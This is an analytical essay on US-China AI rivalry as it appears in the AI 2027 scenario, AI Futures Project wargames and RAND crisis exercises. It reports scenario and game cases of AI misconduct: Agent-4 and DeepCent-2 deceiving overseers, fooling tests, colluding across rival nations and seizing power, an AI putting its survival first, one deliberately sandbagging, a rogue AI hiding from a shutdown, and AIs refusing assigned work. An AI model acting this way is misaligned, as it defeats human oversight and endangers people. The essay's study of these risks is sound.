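| Mid-2026 | China has 12% of the world total, almost half of it working for DeepCent's group | China pools chips and research |
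| February 2027 | OpenBrain has twice as much as DeepCent; Tianwan holds 40% of China's total | China steals Agent-2, US cyberattacks fail, and both sides move forces around Taiwan |
| August 2027 | US companies have 70%, including OpenBrain's 20%; China has 10%, with 60% of that at Tianwan | The US asks for strike plans; China seeks arms control |
| November 2027, slowdown ending only | OpenBrain has 50%, five times DeepCent's share | The US merges its leading AI projects |

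China's share falls from 12% to 10% even though it keeps adding chips, because the rest of the world adds them faster.

### Spies, not satellites

In AI 2027, Beijing learns almost everything important from people inside OpenBrain. About 250 Americans officially know what Agent-2 can do, and Beijing knows too, having had spies in the company for years. Security checks after the theft leave one spy in place, who keeps passing algorithmic secrets to Beijing. Before the Americans catch the spy through wiretaps in August, Beijing also learns the design of Agent-3 and the plans for Agent-4.

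Watching construction would have revealed very little about OpenBrain's acceleration, which comes from better AI working in existing buildings. OpenBrain's AI research multiplier rises from 3 in January to 50 in September, while its computing power grows only at the normal rate. AI 2027 mentions that large data centres are hard to miss, but only as something that might help two governments monitor a treaty.

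Catching the last spy may therefore be a mixed success for Washington, because it protects the design of the next model but leaves China guessing about a rival it already fears. This problem mostly doesn't arise in AI 2027, because a whistleblower tells the *New York Times* about Agent-4 in October, and Beijing learns roughly what it needs to know from the newspaper.

AI 2027 says even less about what Washington knows about China. Opponents of a pause repeatedly argue that DeepCent is just two months behind, but the story never explains how anyone established this. If the true gap were six months, America could probably stop to check whether its AI was safe without losing its lead.

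### If America keeps racing

The whistleblower's memo contains evidence that Agent-4 is working against the people who run it. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and China joins them. A committee of OpenBrain managers and American officials has to decide whether to stop using Agent-4. Those who want to continue argue that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless it sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with kinetic strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. They consider both options extreme and unlikely. The scenario has two endings, depending on how the committee votes.

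In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In November, with DeepCent three months behind, China's leader offers unprecedented concessions in return for a treaty to pause. He fears that America could soon use AI to overthrow his government, and Chinese safety researchers have convinced him that the AI itself may be dangerous. Most of the American public wants to negotiate. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that it makes no sense to stop while winning, and he agrees.

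The refusal makes sense if the lead will be decisive and America controls its own AI. But by then America does not control its AI, because Agent-4 has designed its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4. As in Intelligence Rising, the trailing side makes its best offer when the leader has the least reason to accept it.

In 2028 the race moves from software to factories. Agent-5 convinces the US military that China is using AI to build drones, hypersonic missiles and the means for a nuclear first strike. Chinese AIs make the same argument about America to the Chinese government. Each government responds by creating special economic zones, where it waives regulations and lets AI direct the construction of factories and laboratories. By the end of the year, the zones are producing a million robots a month, and most of the new capacity goes into expanding production further.

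Kokotajlo and colleagues compare this to the Second World War, when car factories switched to making planes and tanks. A modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year, so they guess that a robot economy could double in about a year, and faster while it can still buy supplies from the human economy. The ordinary world economy takes about twenty years to double.

The zones are the scenario's clearest example of a buildup that a rival could both see and understand. Neither side attacks them. Each reacts by building faster, until both have swarms of armed drones and new missile defences.

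But the two governments show this restraint in the story because they rely on advice from DeepCent's AI and Agent-5, which have already agreed to support each other against humanity. Governments without such advisers might behave quite differently, since an industry that doubles every year gives the weaker side a strong reason to strike early.

In 2029 America and China agree to end the arms buildup and replace their AIs with a jointly designed one, Consensus-1, which is supposed to serve both countries. Monitors watch America replace the chips that ran Agent-5, and China replaces its chips too. The real parties to the deal are the two countries' existing AIs, and in mid-2030 Consensus-1 kills almost everyone.

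### If America slows down

In the other ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain eventually shuts Agent-4 off and trains a more transparent replacement, which starts with a multiplier of 20, compared with the 70 that Agent-4 had reached. By December 2027, DeepCent has caught up.

In November, the President tries to protect what remains of the US lead by using the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of OpenBrain's five leading competitors and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world total rises from 20% to 50%. AIs now do all the research on both sides, so brilliant Chinese researchers can no longer make up for China's shortage of chips, and Beijing expects to fall hopelessly behind. An American safety measure has led to a step that looks to China like a major escalation.

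China wants a mutual slowdown and considers war if it can't get one. Diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator. Neither government wants to be seen giving in or trusts technical checks to expose cheating, so they agree on nothing. The United States tightens its export controls again.

Continuing American cyberattacks, and DeepCent's precautions against them, slow the Chinese project by about 25% in December 2027 and 40% in February 2028. By February, OpenBrain's research multiplier is 200 and DeepCent's is 150, so OpenBrain's lead grows each month by 50 months of research at human pace.

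OpenBrain's new AI then sets out three strategies for the President. America can hold back and risk China overtaking it, race for an advantage that would crush China, or make a deal. He chooses to race. China is already making vague threats, but he hopes that it won't fight, and that if it does, the two sides can reach a deal before the war turns nuclear.

Both countries open special economic zones, earlier than in the race ending. The United States builds about a million cars a month, so converting a tenth of its car factories might yield 100,000 robots a month. The planners project a million robots a month by mid-2028, counting specialised factory machines as well as humanoids. Many of the new machines are drones and missiles. Russia hints at countermeasures, and some European leaders call for their own AI programme.

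At a summit in June, American diplomats warn the Chinese that China's newest model, DeepCent-2, is probably deceiving them, and offer to prove it if China hands over the weights. Chinese leaders reasonably suspect a trick and refuse. They do run tests that an American AI designed, but DeepCent-2 effectively controls security in the data centres where the tests run, and it passes. The warning is true, but China can't safely verify it with the help of a rival that wants to win.

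DeepCent-2 then secretly betrays China by offering to cooperate with the American AI in exchange for a share of the resources in space. The two AIs write a peace treaty that both governments like, and design a new AI and new chips to enforce it. In 2030, protests break out in China, and the country's own AI systems sabotage the government's crackdown. A bloodless coup follows, then democratic elections, and then a world government that America obviously controls.

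### War, a deal or effective surrender

AI 2027 concludes that the race to superintelligence will end in "war, a deal, or effective surrender". It argues that the leading country will by default gain a decisive technological and military advantage, and that its rivals will push for an agreement to prevent this and may fight if they can't get one.

"AI 2027" simply assumes that the lead in AI would become decisive. If that is right, the rest of the scenario follows almost by definition, because a state that faces permanent domination can fight, bargain or submit.

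The two endings also show that these outcomes can overlap. Both contain a deal and no war between America and China. The treaty in the slowdown ending amounts to surrender for China, because its government falls within two years. In the race ending, both governments surrender to their AIs without realising it. The authors' formula doesn't include the months of mutual sabotage that come before either deal.

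The deals depend on technology that doesn't exist. Each country gradually replaces its chips and AI systems with new ones bound to uphold the treaty. A government that cheats when the replacement is 30% complete has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that now enforces the treaty, as well as everything its rival has. This is a clever deterrent, but it works only if people can make a superintelligent AI reliably obey a treaty. In the race ending they can't, and the same arrangement leaves Consensus-1 without a rival.

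China's restraint is the least convincing part of AI 2027. China discusses attacking Taiwan in mid-2026 and again in August 2027, and by December in the slowdown ending it is considering war. Its position worsens over that period, yet it never attacks. Real governments are probably more cautious than wargame players whose game is about to end. Still, Beijing has little reason in the scenario to keep waiting, except the hope of a deal that Washington has repeatedly turned down.

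### An invasion in late 2026

*An “Optimistic” 2027 Timeline*, a reply to the scenario, accepts most of its technical assumptions and changes the politics. A trade war causes a global depression, and by early 2026 America has mostly lost its supply of Taiwanese chips. China lacks the compute to keep up with even a slow-growing OpenBrain, and in late 2026 it invades Taiwan, a year or two earlier than planned.

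The United States stays out. Many American politicians don't care much about Taiwan now that the country imports so little from it. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, American companies depend on TSMC, so an attack on Taiwan would also threaten the American lead in AI. Cutting trade with Taiwan might therefore weaken one of its protections.

The invasion mostly succeeds but doesn't give China what it wanted, because TSMC's engineers destroy their own factory to keep it out of Chinese hands. Even optimists expect replacements in America and China to take more than four years, so both countries have to make do with the chips they have. In Intelligence Rising, by contrast, Chinese teams sometimes seized the factories and got them running again.

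China still pools its resources and steals nearly every important American model and technical breakthrough. By early 2027, its best model triples the speed of its research. But thousands of copies of that model think too much alike to replace thousands of researchers, and progress almost stops by the end of the year. The two powers have time to negotiate a treaty but have not yet agreed to one.

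This race ends in a war over chips that leaves neither side dominant, which doesn't fit any of the three outcomes very well. The timeline's author calls it semi-plausible but not the most likely future, and the word "optimistic" in the title is partly a joke. No invasion had happened by early December 2026. The timeline is more useful for its point that destroying the chip supply could remove the pressure to act quickly, provided both sides are still far from superintelligence at the time.

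### The record to December 2026

*AI 2027* dates China's first major decision to mid-2026 and the theft to February 2027, so events have tested very few of its claims about governments.

Outsiders can partly check the scenario's claim that China has concentrated its chips. The scenario puts computing power equal to 2 million H100s at Tianwan by February 2027. If Huawei's campus near Hohhot kept doubling every three months from the equivalent of 81,000 H100s in August 2026, it would reach about 324,000 by then, roughly a sixth of the Tianwan figure. The campus also belongs to one company, so it is not evidence of a national project. Epoch AI's map is incomplete and could be missing a larger Chinese site, but a site drawing two gigawatts, as Tianwan does in the scenario, would be hard to hide.

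The gap between Chinese and American models is harder to judge. When AI 2027 was written, the one real comparison was between R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025, and OpenAI's comparable o1, released a month earlier. AI 2027 judges that the true gap was wider, because OpenAI had probably been working on o1 for many months, and puts DeepCent six months behind in mid-2026. Release dates understate the leader's advantage when it keeps its best models to itself. The estimate of smuggled chips is even harder to check, because smugglers have reason to hide their sales.

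In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. It found that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the qualitative predictions were on track. The best score on a well-known programming benchmark was 74.5% in mid-2025, compared with a predicted 85%. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion. Computing power grew mostly as predicted.

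In the scenario, the step from fully automated coding to superintelligence takes about nine months. If progress continued at 65% of the scenario's pace, that step would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors moved this to between mid-2028 and mid-2030 to allow for slower growth in chips and research staff. A transition of nearly two years would give a trailing government much longer to notice what was happening, and both sides longer to negotiate before either was close to winning.

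The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved in both directions. Daniel Kokotajlo's median year for AGI was 2027 in January 2025, 2028 a month later and the end of 2029 by that August, according to the project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved up his median date for when a company would rather lose all its human programmers than its AI ones, from late 2029 to mid-2028. On 10 November 2026, the project published an update titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

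### Criticisms and replies

Many readers took 2027 as the authors' firm prediction, and some saw their later dates as a retreat. In January 2026, Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported that they now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s and superintelligence in 2034. Kokotajlo replied that they had chosen 2027 as the single most likely year, and that their median forecasts were already somewhat later when they published. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander suggested reading the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning he saw about an 80% chance that events would move more slowly.

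The reply is accurate, but the title and the month-by-month dates made the misunderstanding likely. The authors added a clarification to the website in November 2025, more than seven months after publication.

Criticism of the research multiplier matters more, because the desperation in August 2027 depends on it. In the scenario, AI makes research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. In a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI, open-source developers took longer to finish their tasks when they were allowed to use early-2025 AI tools. Technical staff at Anthropic later gave a median estimate that AI had doubled their coding speed. The AI Futures Project points out that doubling coding speed accelerates research as a whole by much less, because researchers still have to wait for experiments to run.

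The authors accepted in their February grading that this prediction was behind schedule. A critic took the grading to mean that AI's boost to research had reached only 17% of the predicted level. The *AI 2027* side replied on Second Thoughts that the number refers to the pace of progress, not the size of the boost. It was low mostly because they had come to think that AI was helping less in early 2025 than they first assumed. The correction is fair, but it also means their starting point was wrong. The evidence is also dated now, and the authors have since shortened their forecasts.

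With smaller multipliers, the trailing side would still fall further behind, but more slowly. With multipliers of 3 and 2, for example, the gap would grow by one month every month. A government could tolerate that for quite a while, and might reasonably build more chip factories before considering a missile strike.

The race between American companies is also closer than AI 2027 predicted. In the scenario, OpenBrain starts three to nine months ahead of its domestic competitors, but the AI Futures Project, in grading the scenario, puts the real lead at zero to two months. A reader commented on the grading that companies now seem to release their best coding models within about a month of having them. If so, China could learn much about American capabilities by using the products, and would depend less on spies than it does in the scenario. It would also have several leading companies to steal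 from, and stopping any one of them would achieve little.

*AI 2027* acknowledges how uncertain its later chapters are. It says the progress it describes in 2027 could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower, and it compares predicting a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. It also stresses that neither ending is a recommendation. Its authors prefer the decision to slow down but reject many of the choices that follow it, and *Plan A* sets out their own recommendations.

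In AI 2027, China is always behind the United States, usually well informed and surprisingly patient. A real Chinese government that was less sure of the facts might do nothing because it doubted that superintelligence was near, or it might attack in August 2027 because it overestimated the American lead.

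## The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises

The AI Futures Project chose every move that China makes in its scenario *AI 2027*, including the decision never to attack. It also runs a tabletop exercise in which other people play the governments from roughly the same starting point, and these players are sometimes more aggressive. According to the project's *About Us* page, every game has included cyberattacks, some have included an invasion of Taiwan, and a few have included a full world war.

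### Half-hour rounds and a dice roll

According to the organisers, a game needs 8 to 14 people and takes four hours, though one player remembers more than six. It opens in April 2027 on the scenario's timeline. An American company has just built an AI that can outdo the best human programmers, and China has stolen the model weights and runs its own copy. The project starts there because it considers this the last point in the scenario that is even close to a robust prediction. It doubts that governments will intervene heavily before somebody automates research engineering, and expects them to consider extreme moves afterwards.

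In these games, the Chinese player already has a copy of a leading American model, and both governments know they are in a race, with about nine months to go before superintelligence. The games can show how people behave in that situation, but they leave out the earlier period in which a rival sees data centres being built and does not know what they are for.

*A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, a June 2025 post in Steven Adler's newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, describes one of these games from his experience as a player. A dozen people took part. Two of them played the US President and the President's chief of staff, one played the entire AI safety community, and Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, played the AI. Other games also have players for China, Europe and the leading AI companies. Each round lasts half an hour and represents a few months, during which the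 AI becomes more capable at the pace that *AI 2027* forecasts.

Adler rolled dice at the start to determine his AI's goals. The AI wasn't evil, but it would put its own survival above doing right by humanity if it had to choose. In other games, the AI player draws from a set of aligned, misaligned and mixed goals, and the other players may not know the result. In one game, the Western AI was aligned but kept holding back its abilities, which horrified the players on its own side because they took it as proof of misalignment. The AI player explained afterwards that it had been trying to ensure a smooth transition.

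Dice select the AI's goals from a range the organisers choose. The player acting as President therefore has to decide whether to trust the AI without being sure of its goals, much as a real president would, whereas a reader of *AI 2027* does not. One participant thought a game unrealistic because the mix of possible goals was too optimistic.

Nobody can realistically play a superintelligence. Adler says his plans were probably all worse than a real one's. When a reader of *AI 2027* suggested that an AI facing shutdown could plant a backdoor in the company's network or let a competitor steal its weights, the scenario's team replied that nobody had tried this in the wargames, perhaps for lack of imagination. The final rounds therefore deserve the least trust, since the AI is by then supposed to be far smarter than any player.

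### More than 30 games

The AI Futures Project says there have been over 30 games. *AI 2027* drew on more than a dozen of them, with hundreds of different players, according to its credits. The project's later scenario, *Plan A*, also draws on tabletop exercises. Past players include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, congressional staff and journalists. The organisers don't mention any Chinese officials, so these games share a weakness with Intelligence Rising, in which mostly Western players imagined how Beijing would act.

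Tabletop games shaped *AI 2027*, and the scenario now supplies the games' starting position and speed of AI progress. A facilitator from the *AI 2027* team ran Adler's game. A game that ends much as *AI 2027* does therefore adds little independent support for the forecast. For example, players can't find out that AI progress is slower than the scenario assumes, because the organisers fix the pace in advance.

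The differences between the exercises and the scenario are more informative. Players who start from a similar position sometimes fight an open war, so China's restraint in the scenario looks like one possibility among several. The organisers give no figures, only "sometimes" and "a few", so we can't tell how likely war is.

Many games also end with a winner neither government intended. Sometimes the governments barely react and the leading company ends up in charge. In the podcast *Wargames, Superintelligence & Quitting OpenAI* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo discusses why so many of the games end with one person taking over the world. If this could realistically happen, Beijing has to worry about both American power and who will control an American superintelligence, and a promise from the US President might not reassure it much.

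### Optimal China

Thomas Kwa has played two variants that differ in which government takes the danger seriously. In one, similar to *Plan A*, the American leadership is much more worried about AI and much more competent than the organisers expect. It leads an international agreement to pause AI for as long as possible, and the humans win easily.

In the other variant, "Optimal China", the Chinese government is the worried and competent one, and it regards both human extinction and American dominance as unacceptable. The companies, Europe and the other human players behave roughly as the participants expect them to in reality. China failed to get a pause, and the AIs won easily.

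Kwa's explanation is that China has much less leverage than the United States, because America has more computing power and international influence. Leverage depends on what each side gets if the talks fail. Without a deal, America probably wins the race, with some risk that AI takes over. China probably loses whether or not AI takes over, so it will accept almost any American offer that gives it a share of the future.

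Some invented numbers make the asymmetry clearer. Suppose American leaders value winning the race at 100, a shared future under a deal at 60 and an AI takeover at 0. If they think racing carries a probability *r* of takeover and otherwise ends in victory, a deal is better for them only when

100(1 − *r*) < 60,

which means that *r* must be above 40%. Leaders who put the risk at 10% value racing at 90 and turn the deal down. China expects about 0 from an American victory as well as from a takeover, so it would accept a deal worth 60 to it, or one worth 10.

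China could change America's answer only by making the deal more attractive, convincing American leaders that the risk was higher, or making racing less likely to succeed, and it had trouble with all three.

China had little to offer, because the United States already expects to beat it and would gain little from its restraint. A promise to stop is valuable when it comes from the leading country. Kwa thinks that even if China put all its resources into closing the compute gap and was ahead on safety, it would still be in a difficult position if the United States and its leading company didn't care about an AI takeover.

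China also had no proof that the AI was dangerous. The AI in this game sought power but observed some ethical limits. The American companies' safety testers mostly looked for flagrant misbehaviour, which this AI avoided, so they found nothing wrong. A Chinese warning would have contradicted the companies' own test results.

China would probably have struggled to find allies, too. In the other variant, where America led the pause, even economic partners such as Brazil would not support China's counterproposal because they were afraid to oppose the United States. In Optimal China, a coalition might have threatened American companies with the loss of markets or materials more effectively than China could alone.

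China's remaining option is force. If sabotage halved America's chance of winning, and a failed race were worth nothing to America, racing would be worth 45 in the example above (half of 90) and the deal would become the better choice. China has hackers, missiles and the ability to threaten Taiwan. Kokotajlo thought the Chinese side could have played more boldly and wanted to try the variant again with China pushing harder for a deal early on, although the late start left China little time. The game therefore shows only that one Chinese team failed to get a pause, not that every Chinese strategy would fail.

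Threatening force would be extremely dangerous, and the calculation leaves out retaliation. It also assumes that American leaders would bargain, but they might instead rush to finish before the next attack, as the surviving projects did in Intelligence Rising.

### Missiles and the value of Taiwan

In the Optimal China game, conventional missiles destroyed much of the world's computing power. Kwa doesn't say who launched them. Taiwan immediately became more important because a month of its chip production now equaled a larger share of the remaining computing power.

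Suppose the world has 100 units of computing power and Taiwan adds 4 a month. Strikes on data centres then destroy 60 units. Taiwan's monthly output rises from 4% of the world's computing power to 10%, even though its factories make no more chips. Whoever controls those factories can rebuild fastest, so the strikes give both sides a stronger reason to fight over the island. A government planning such a strike as a limited operation could easily miss this effect.

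Some readers think the AI Futures Project still gives Taiwan too little weight. A commenter on *AI 2027 versus World War 2027* wants the project to revise its computing forecast to include the possibility that China draws roughly level by cutting off some of America's supply. That would give China leverage if it could not catch up by building. In the Optimal China game, however, catching up would not have been enough on its own, because an even race between two badly controlled AIs can still end with the AIs in charge.

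The AIs gained influence in that game mostly by persuasion. After a certain point, everyone who mattered needed an AI adviser, and the AIs used every conflict between humans to advance their own goals. Players under their influence could rewrite the document that set out how the AI should behave, which would turn an obedient system into a dangerous one. Rivalry between states is therefore useful to a misaligned AI even if neither state attacks. The result depends heavily on how persuasive the AIs are, and Kwa isn't sure that real AIs will be as persuasive as the ones in the games.

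Luck could also explain part of the difference between the variants, because Kwa describes one game of each and the AI's goals were drawn separately. The organisers also made the stronger country cautious in one variant and the weaker country cautious in the other. The results fit Kwa's view that leverage decides whether a pause happens, but a better test would add one game in which a cautious China leads and another in which a cautious United States is behind. An American refusal is also partly built into Optimal China, because the American players are supposed to act as people expect America to act.

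### A shutdown that came too late

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a player's account in the newsletter The Real AI, describes a game in Washington based on *AI 2027*, played by former government officials and well-known AI thinkers. The AI went conspicuously rogue, which gave the players the clear warning that China lacked. They agreed on an international shutdown and unplugged all the servers, but this took a few months of game time, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers around the world.

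In a discussion after play, most of the players agreed that the humans would probably lose. The humans had also switched off every other AI that might have been able to fight the rogue one. The loss is only the players' forecast, but their reasoning points to a weakness in any plan to negotiate once the danger is obvious, which is that two governments can make a deal and keep it but still be too late.

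In two other games, the AIs held up progress. In one, the Trump administration had taken over an American AI company, so the company's AI refused to work on new capabilities until people it trusted were put in charge, though it was still willing to sabotage China's programme. In the other, all the AIs were misaligned and refused to build more powerful successors because they doubted they could control them. A foreign government counting chips in satellite images could not have known that research had stalled, and might have attacked anyway.

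| Game | What the governments did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious United States | Joined an American-led pause | Humans won easily |
| Optimal China | China sought a pause and failed; missiles destroyed data centres | AIs won easily |
| Washington exercise | Agreed on an international shutdown | Players thought a hidden AI would probably win |
| American AI refuses to work | Kept racing | Not reported |

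These accounts don't reliably show how often players choose sabotage, strikes, an invasion or a deal. They cover only four of more than 30 games, and people are more likely to write about a memorable game than a dull one. The organisers say every game includes cyberattacks, but the accounts hardly mention any. Because the accounts leave so much out, their silence about an invasion of Taiwan is only weak evidence that none took place.

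### Two and a half minutes per move

Players can try almost anything, and a game master decides what happens. One participant wanted accurate responses to players' creative strategies and felt that the simulation was limited because the game master had to improvise decisions quickly. The same player had learned about as much from a similar wargame that took only an hour and a half.

If a dozen players each make one important move in a half-hour round, the game master has at most two and a half minutes per move, less any time spent talking. That might include deciding whether a missile gets through, how much computing power it destroys and how the public reacts. Military analysts could spend months on any of these questions. The commenter who wanted a new computing forecast also asked the team to publish the exercise's rules, which would help outsiders see how much is left to judgement.

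The game master's rulings affect some results more than others. When someone playing China orders a cyberattack, the order shows what that person thought was worth trying, but the game master largely decides whether the attack succeeds. The organisers' report of cyberattacks in every game is therefore better evidence of how players behave than the endings are of what would really happen.

The effects of the players' moves and the game master's rulings are hard to separate after the first round. A game master who rules that an early cyberattack failed may push China towards using missiles, while one who lets it succeed may make a deal possible. If the same few people run most of the games, their views on deterrence or missile defence could produce a pattern that looks like evidence of how governments behave. Publishing the main rulings alongside the players' moves would make this easier to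 check.

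## RAND's Two Moonshots and Cyber Surprise exercises

In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players act as the US president's senior advisers. They are told of an alarming event and argue about what the president should do. No game master decides outcomes, such as whether a missile gets through. The organisers write the second turn in advance, so the crisis develops the same way whatever the players recommend. The exercises are therefore fairly good evidence of how knowledgeable Americans reason when they have to make a decision, but poor evidence of where that decision would lead.

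Two Moonshots comes closest to a visible buildup, because in it China has started an enormous AI programme but hasn't yet succeeded. Players heard the same briefing but gave very different advice, depending largely on what they thought AGI was and how long a lead in it would last.

### A crisis meeting in two hours

RAND first used the "Day After" format to study nuclear proliferation, long before it was applied to AI. RAND's *Strategic Information Warfare* describes a later version about a US-Iran conflict centred on a threat to Saudi Arabia. Senior national security figures and people from the telecommunications industry played it six times while the organisers kept revising it.

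The AI exercises take two hours, need 10 to 16 people and require no preparation. Participants usually play the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level officials who prepare decisions for the president, and the facilitator runs the meeting as the National Security Advisor. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) explains that the role-play is light. Whoever plays the Treasury secretary, for example, should look after the Treasury's interests but needn't imitate a real secretary or stick to the department's line.

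In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The players then work out what it means for American security, discuss options prepared by their "staff", and recommend one to the president. The second turn repeats this after the crisis has developed, usually for the worse. At the end, the players reconsider their first advice given what they now know, and some groups also discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

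The crisis is set 12 to 18 months in the future, and everything the scenario doesn't mention stays as it is today. Players therefore don't have to imagine a different world, but the exercises become dated quickly. Robot Insurgency, for example, is set in late 2025 or early 2026.

RAND runs the exercises because it expects American policy on AGI to come mostly out of crises. AGI's effects could be very large, and nobody knows what form they will take, so Congress and the agencies probably won't have dealt with them in advance. Notetakers therefore listen for the judgements that most shaped the discussion, and for the capabilities and ready-made plans that players wished they had. RAND analysts then compare the notes from several runs.

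Throughout the series, RAND reports that players' advice depended on their judgements about a few key issues. This includes Viral Uplift, a scenario in which an AI-generated virus escapes by accident and causes a pandemic. Its 119 players disagreed about, among other things, whether AI was transforming biological weapons or just making them somewhat easier to build. The specific judgements that divided players are more informative than the general result, because notetakers who look for key judgements will nearly always find some.

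The 52 runs that Girven counted took more than 1,400 player hours, with 13 to 14 people per run. Many of RAND's games have little to do with a rival's buildup. For instance, a RAND report from November 2026 covers 26 games about economic crisis and its effects on business and civil society. The Two Moonshots findings come from six runs.

### A $200 billion programme and a company that wants help

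Two Moonshots opened with the intelligence report on China's $200 billion programme, and players had to decide how far to believe its 12-month timetable. Even if the agencies had correctly reported Beijing's decision, Beijing could have misjudged what its engineers could do.

The timetable is doubtful because the programme might well run short of chips long before it ran short of money. If half the money went on chips, at an invented price of $25,000 for computing power equal to one H100, it would buy the equivalent of roughly 4 million H100s. That is about 50 times what Huawei's campus near Hohhot held in August 2026. *AI 2027*, which takes China's prospects seriously, has the country adding only 1.5 million in the year to mid-2026.

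A real programme with a one-year deadline would also need buildings and power lines within months, which satellites could see. A real government could use those months to check the intelligence, but the players had to give their first advice within the hour.

Participants discussed what was holding American AI companies back and, according to Predd and colleagues, often recommended capital investment and looser energy regulation. Both would help in a long race, but neither fits a 12-month deadline very well, since a power plant approved in the first month would probably not be running by the twelfth.

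Players also saw a chance to give the companies proprietary, sensitive or even classified government data. Sharing data could be much faster than building a power plant, but it would put government secrets inside companies that foreign spies already want to infiltrate, as Beijing's spies do in *AI 2027*.

Other options were aimed at China. Some players favoured holding back its AI progress, while others wanted to reach an understanding with Beijing, even if America had to give up some of its advantage.

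In the second turn, a leading American company announces that its model has crossed a performance threshold it considers AGI, and asks for direct government support. If the company is right, America has already won the race the players had been discussing. But the company has a reason to overstate what its model can do, and the claim is hard to check because "AGI" has no agreed definition.

The government would have trouble checking the company's claim. Players in Robot Insurgency pointed out that AI expertise is concentrated in private companies, so Washington might have to ask the company itself, or a competitor, whether the claim was true. Players in Two Moonshots wanted the government to develop its own understanding of frontier AI at home and abroad, and to have a framework for working with AI companies. The framework would presumably work much better if the two sides had agreed on it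 before the company asked for help.

The second turn also makes China the follower. If an American company has AGI, Beijing faces the danger that worried Washington in the first turn, and Chinese leaders may see their own $200 billion programme as the minimum response. American players could make this point if they thought of it, but nobody was assigned to.

### What the advice depended on

The most important disagreement was about whether AGI would give a first-mover advantage. Players who thought so recommended a more aggressive response, even at some risk to stability with China. Players debated exactly how American security would suffer if China reached AGI first, and wanted the government to be able to assess quickly whether the advantage would last.

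An invented example shows how far apart two sensible people can end up. One adviser thinks China has a 50% chance of meeting its deadline and that there is a 60% chance that the resulting lead would last. The danger that has to be prevented is then

0.5 × 0.6 = 30%.

Another adviser, who has read the same intelligence report, puts the two figures at 10% and 20%, which gives a 2% chance of lasting Chinese dominance. Neither estimate is absurd, but the first adviser's 30% is 15 times as high. Some people might think a 30% chance justifies sabotage, while a 2% chance probably calls for better intelligence and more power plants.

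Advice also depended on how much time players thought they had, which depended partly on what they meant by AGI. Some definitions require only that an AI match people at every intellectual task, while others emphasise how quickly it could then become superhuman. A player with the first kind of system in mind can expect armies and companies to take a long time to put it to use, so the president has time to gather more information. With the second kind, a few weeks might matter. Two advisers can therefore disagree about how urgent the situation is because they define AGI differently.

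Predd and colleagues note that carrying out the aggressive responses would also mean bypassing the government's traditional procedures. This is understandable if the deadline is real, but people convinced that there is no time would be skipping the checks most likely to reveal that the Chinese timetable is fanciful or that the American company has exaggerated.

Players who worried more about falling behind China than about AI's threat to humanity wanted to hold China back or speed America up, while those who emphasised safety risks were more willing to give up some advantage in return for an entente.

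A player could easily hold both beliefs. Someone who expects the first AGI to dominate the world, and also doubts that anyone can control it, has reason to fear an American victory nearly as much as a Chinese one. That makes a deal very attractive, but cheating on it also becomes attractive if that person comes to think control is possible after all. Many players of Intelligence Rising held both beliefs, yet no team put off deployment over imminent safety concerns. Worrying about safety in a two-hour discussion may not keep a government to an entente when it is about to win.

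The pattern from Two Moonshots also doesn't establish whether the belief shaped the advice. A player who arrives wanting to be tough on China may find the theory of lasting first-mover advantage convincing because it supports toughness. RAND could test this by briefing half of the groups that rivals could copy AGI within six months and the other half that a lead would last ten years. If the second half gave much more aggressive advice, the belief would be at least partly responsible.

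### When the capability already exists

Two Moonshots gives Washington a year's warning. In Cyber Surprise, which RAND wrote up in March 2026, China already has the capability, so American officials can no longer prevent it.

This ought to change the value of the options considerably. Sabotage can delay an unfinished programme, but once China has a working model it can copy the weights to other sites, so wrecking one data centre may achieve very little. Money for American laboratories arrives too late to stop the next attack, though it might help with later ones. Protecting networks and deterring China from using its model both become much more valuable. A deal would have to limit how the two countries use their AI, which is harder to check than whether either is building a very large data centre.

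The evidence also differs, because officials can only argue about a forecast while a programme is still planned, whereas they can examine real damage once somebody has used the capability. They may not know who caused it, however.

In the first turn of the Robot Insurgency exercise, a huge cyberattack hits autonomous vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and causes disruption across the United States, and there are reports of similar attacks around the world. The intelligence agencies can't say who did it. In four runs, Smith and colleagues found that players' preferred response depended on whom they blamed.

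| Suspected attacker | Response players favoured | China's role |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and move to pre-empt Chinese action elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait | Target |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly, before the agent spreads further | Essential partner |

Players thought these responses were incompatible. The United States can hardly rush forces towards the Taiwan Strait while asking Beijing for close cooperation on computer security.

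Naming the most likely culprit isn't enough to settle the matter, because one mistake may be much worse than the other. Suppose that mobilising against China when a rogue AI is responsible does 100 units of harm, and that seeking China's help when China is responsible does 60. If *p* is the probability that China did it, mobilising is the better choice only when

60*p* > 100(1 − *p*),

which means that *p* must be above 62.5%. Officials who are 55% sure that China attacked them should still hold back. With the two harms reversed, they should mobilise even at 40%. The figures are invented, but a real committee would have to make some such comparison, and it would be making it a few days after an attack on an American city.

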